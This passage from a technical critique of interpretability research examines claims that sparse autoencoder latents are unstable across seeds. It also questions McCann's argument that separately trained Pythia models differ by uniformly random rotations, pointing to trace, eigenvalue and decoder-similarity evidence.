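However, large subspaces overlap heavily by chance. A random r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space contains on average r/d of a vector's squared length, which is 60% for 460 of 768 dimensions. The effective-rank comparison uses only stable latents of the same SAEs as a baseline, and Gerasimov and colleagues mention a random baseline for subspace overlap only in their synthetic experiment. The transfer on GPT-2 also worked for stable latents, so it isn't specific to unstable ones. A more informative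 test would measure whether one run's unstable subspace captures another run's unstable directions better than the first run's stable subspace of the same size does, or better than the principal directions of the activations do.

Gerasimov and colleagues found clearer evidence of shared structure in a second experiment. They trained a linear classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions alone, then applied it to other runs, where it worked almost as well, with F1 scores of roughly 0.7. (The F1 score combines the share of flagged latents that are unstable with the share of unstable latents that are flagged.) Labelling every latent unstable would score only about 0.18. So unstable latents tend to point into the same part of the space in different runs. But this doesn't establish that the runs use different bases for one subspace. A subspace contains the opposite of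 every direction in it, whereas a linear classifier selects the directions on one side of a boundary, and it could succeed because many unstable latents share a single component.

### Twenty features in a plane

Gerasimov and colleagues also built synthetic data in which some features share a subspace. They placed 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 in general directions and 20 in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, all with coefficient 1. TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly. The latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions less well.

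Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the SAEs recover the plane but not the individual features in it. Their evidence is that the latents for these features have a lower effective rank than the other latents, and that the subspaces they span overlap across runs clearly more than random subspaces would. This shows that the plane influences every run, but it doesn't show that any run recovers the plane exactly.

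The low rate of return suggests that many of these latents point outside the plane. If each run had one latent in the plane, at a random angle, the two would match, meaning they fall within 46° of each other, about 25% of the time. With 20 latents per run at random angles in the plane, nearly every one would have a match, and with four spaced a quarter turn apart, every one would. Perhaps a few latents cover the plane and return reliably, while the others are surplus and point elsewhere. If four of the 20 always returned and the rest never did, the average would be 20%. Surplus latents could then explain much of the instability without any rotation inside the plane.

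The data do determine the 20 directions. Every coefficient is 1, so when only one of the plane's features is present, its contribution lies near one of 20 separate points, and rotating the plane would move those points. To find them, Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs with exactly one active unstable latent, subtracted the contributions of all other latents, and grouped the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centres matched the true features much better than the original latents had.

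This method requires knowing how many features lie in the plane, so it wouldn't work directly on a language model. But it shows that an unstable direction can still be identifiable from the data by other means. When Gerasimov and colleagues put the cluster centres into the decoder, froze them and retrained the encoder, reconstruction didn't improve, so the reconstruction objective didn't favour the better directions.

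### Rotations between language models

All the comparisons so far are between SAEs trained on the same language model. The activations of two language models trained from different seeds may differ by a rotation before anyone trains an SAE. Such a rotation acts on the whole activation space, so it can't explain why SAEs trained on one model disagree.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, looked for such rotations among nine versions of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds. He recorded their activations on the same text and compared one model with each of the other eight at seven places in the network. For each of these 56 comparisons, he used a Procrustes fit to find the orthogonal matrix R that brings one set of activations closest to the other.

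Without the rotation, an SAE trained on the first model reconstructed the other models' activations badly, and at most layers it did worse than always predicting the mean. With the rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance. Good reconstruction doesn't require the models to have the same features. In a small transformer that McCann trained on bracket sequences, an SAE also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations. A rotation that aligns the covariances might therefore be enough. Individual latents agreed less well. In Pythia, the rotation raised the average correlation between a latent's activations on the two models from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer.

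Separately trained models seem to be related by an approximate rotation in other settings. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) fitted Procrustes rotations between language models trained on different languages. After rotation, the French representation nearest to an English one was the correct counterpart 98% of the time at the best layer. The remaining differences were spread over many dimensions, and more flexible maps didn't improve the matching.

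McCann makes a stronger claim: that the rotations are uniformly random, meaning that every rotation of the 512-dimensional space is equally likely. In a LessWrong post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, he invites scrutiny of this point in particular. His first piece of evidence is the distance between R and the identity matrix, which averaged 31.99. A uniformly random rotation would give about 32. But since RᵀR = I,

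‖R − I‖² = tr(RᵀR) − 2tr(R) + tr(I) = 2d − 2tr(R)

The distance therefore depends only on the trace, the sum of the 512 diagonal entries of R. A distance of 31.99 means the trace is about 0.3, so the average diagonal entry is nearly zero. Any rotation whose trace is zero lies exactly √1024 = 32 from the identity. One example is the cyclic shift, a non-random map that moves every coordinate one place along and the last to the front.

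McCann therefore also compared the eigenvalues of R with those of random rotations. The eigenvalues of a rotation lie on the unit circle in the complex plane, and he found no detectable difference in their distribution around it. The cyclic shift would also pass this test, because its 512 eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the circle. He ruled out rotations close to a permutation of the coordinates, which excludes the shift itself. But the shift can be written in another orthonormal basis, where it no longer resembles a permutation but has the same trace and eigenvalues. If all 56 rotations were equal to one such matrix, they would pass all of McCann's tests without being random. Supporting uniformity would also require showing that the eigenvectors vary randomly from pair to pair.

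A further reason for doubt is that the SAEs McCann trained separately on the different Pythia models had similar decoders before any rotation. At most layers, the average cosine between a decoder direction and its best match was 0.91 to 0.93. If a random rotation separated the models, and each decoder followed its own model's activations, the best match among 4,096 directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16. McCann explains the high cosines by saying that the decoders align while the encoders read from rotated activations, but a decoder has to reconstruct those same rotated activations. The SAEs may instead have started from the same initial weights and changed little during training, which used only about 65,000 tokens. The high cosines would then reflect the shared starting point rather than shared features.
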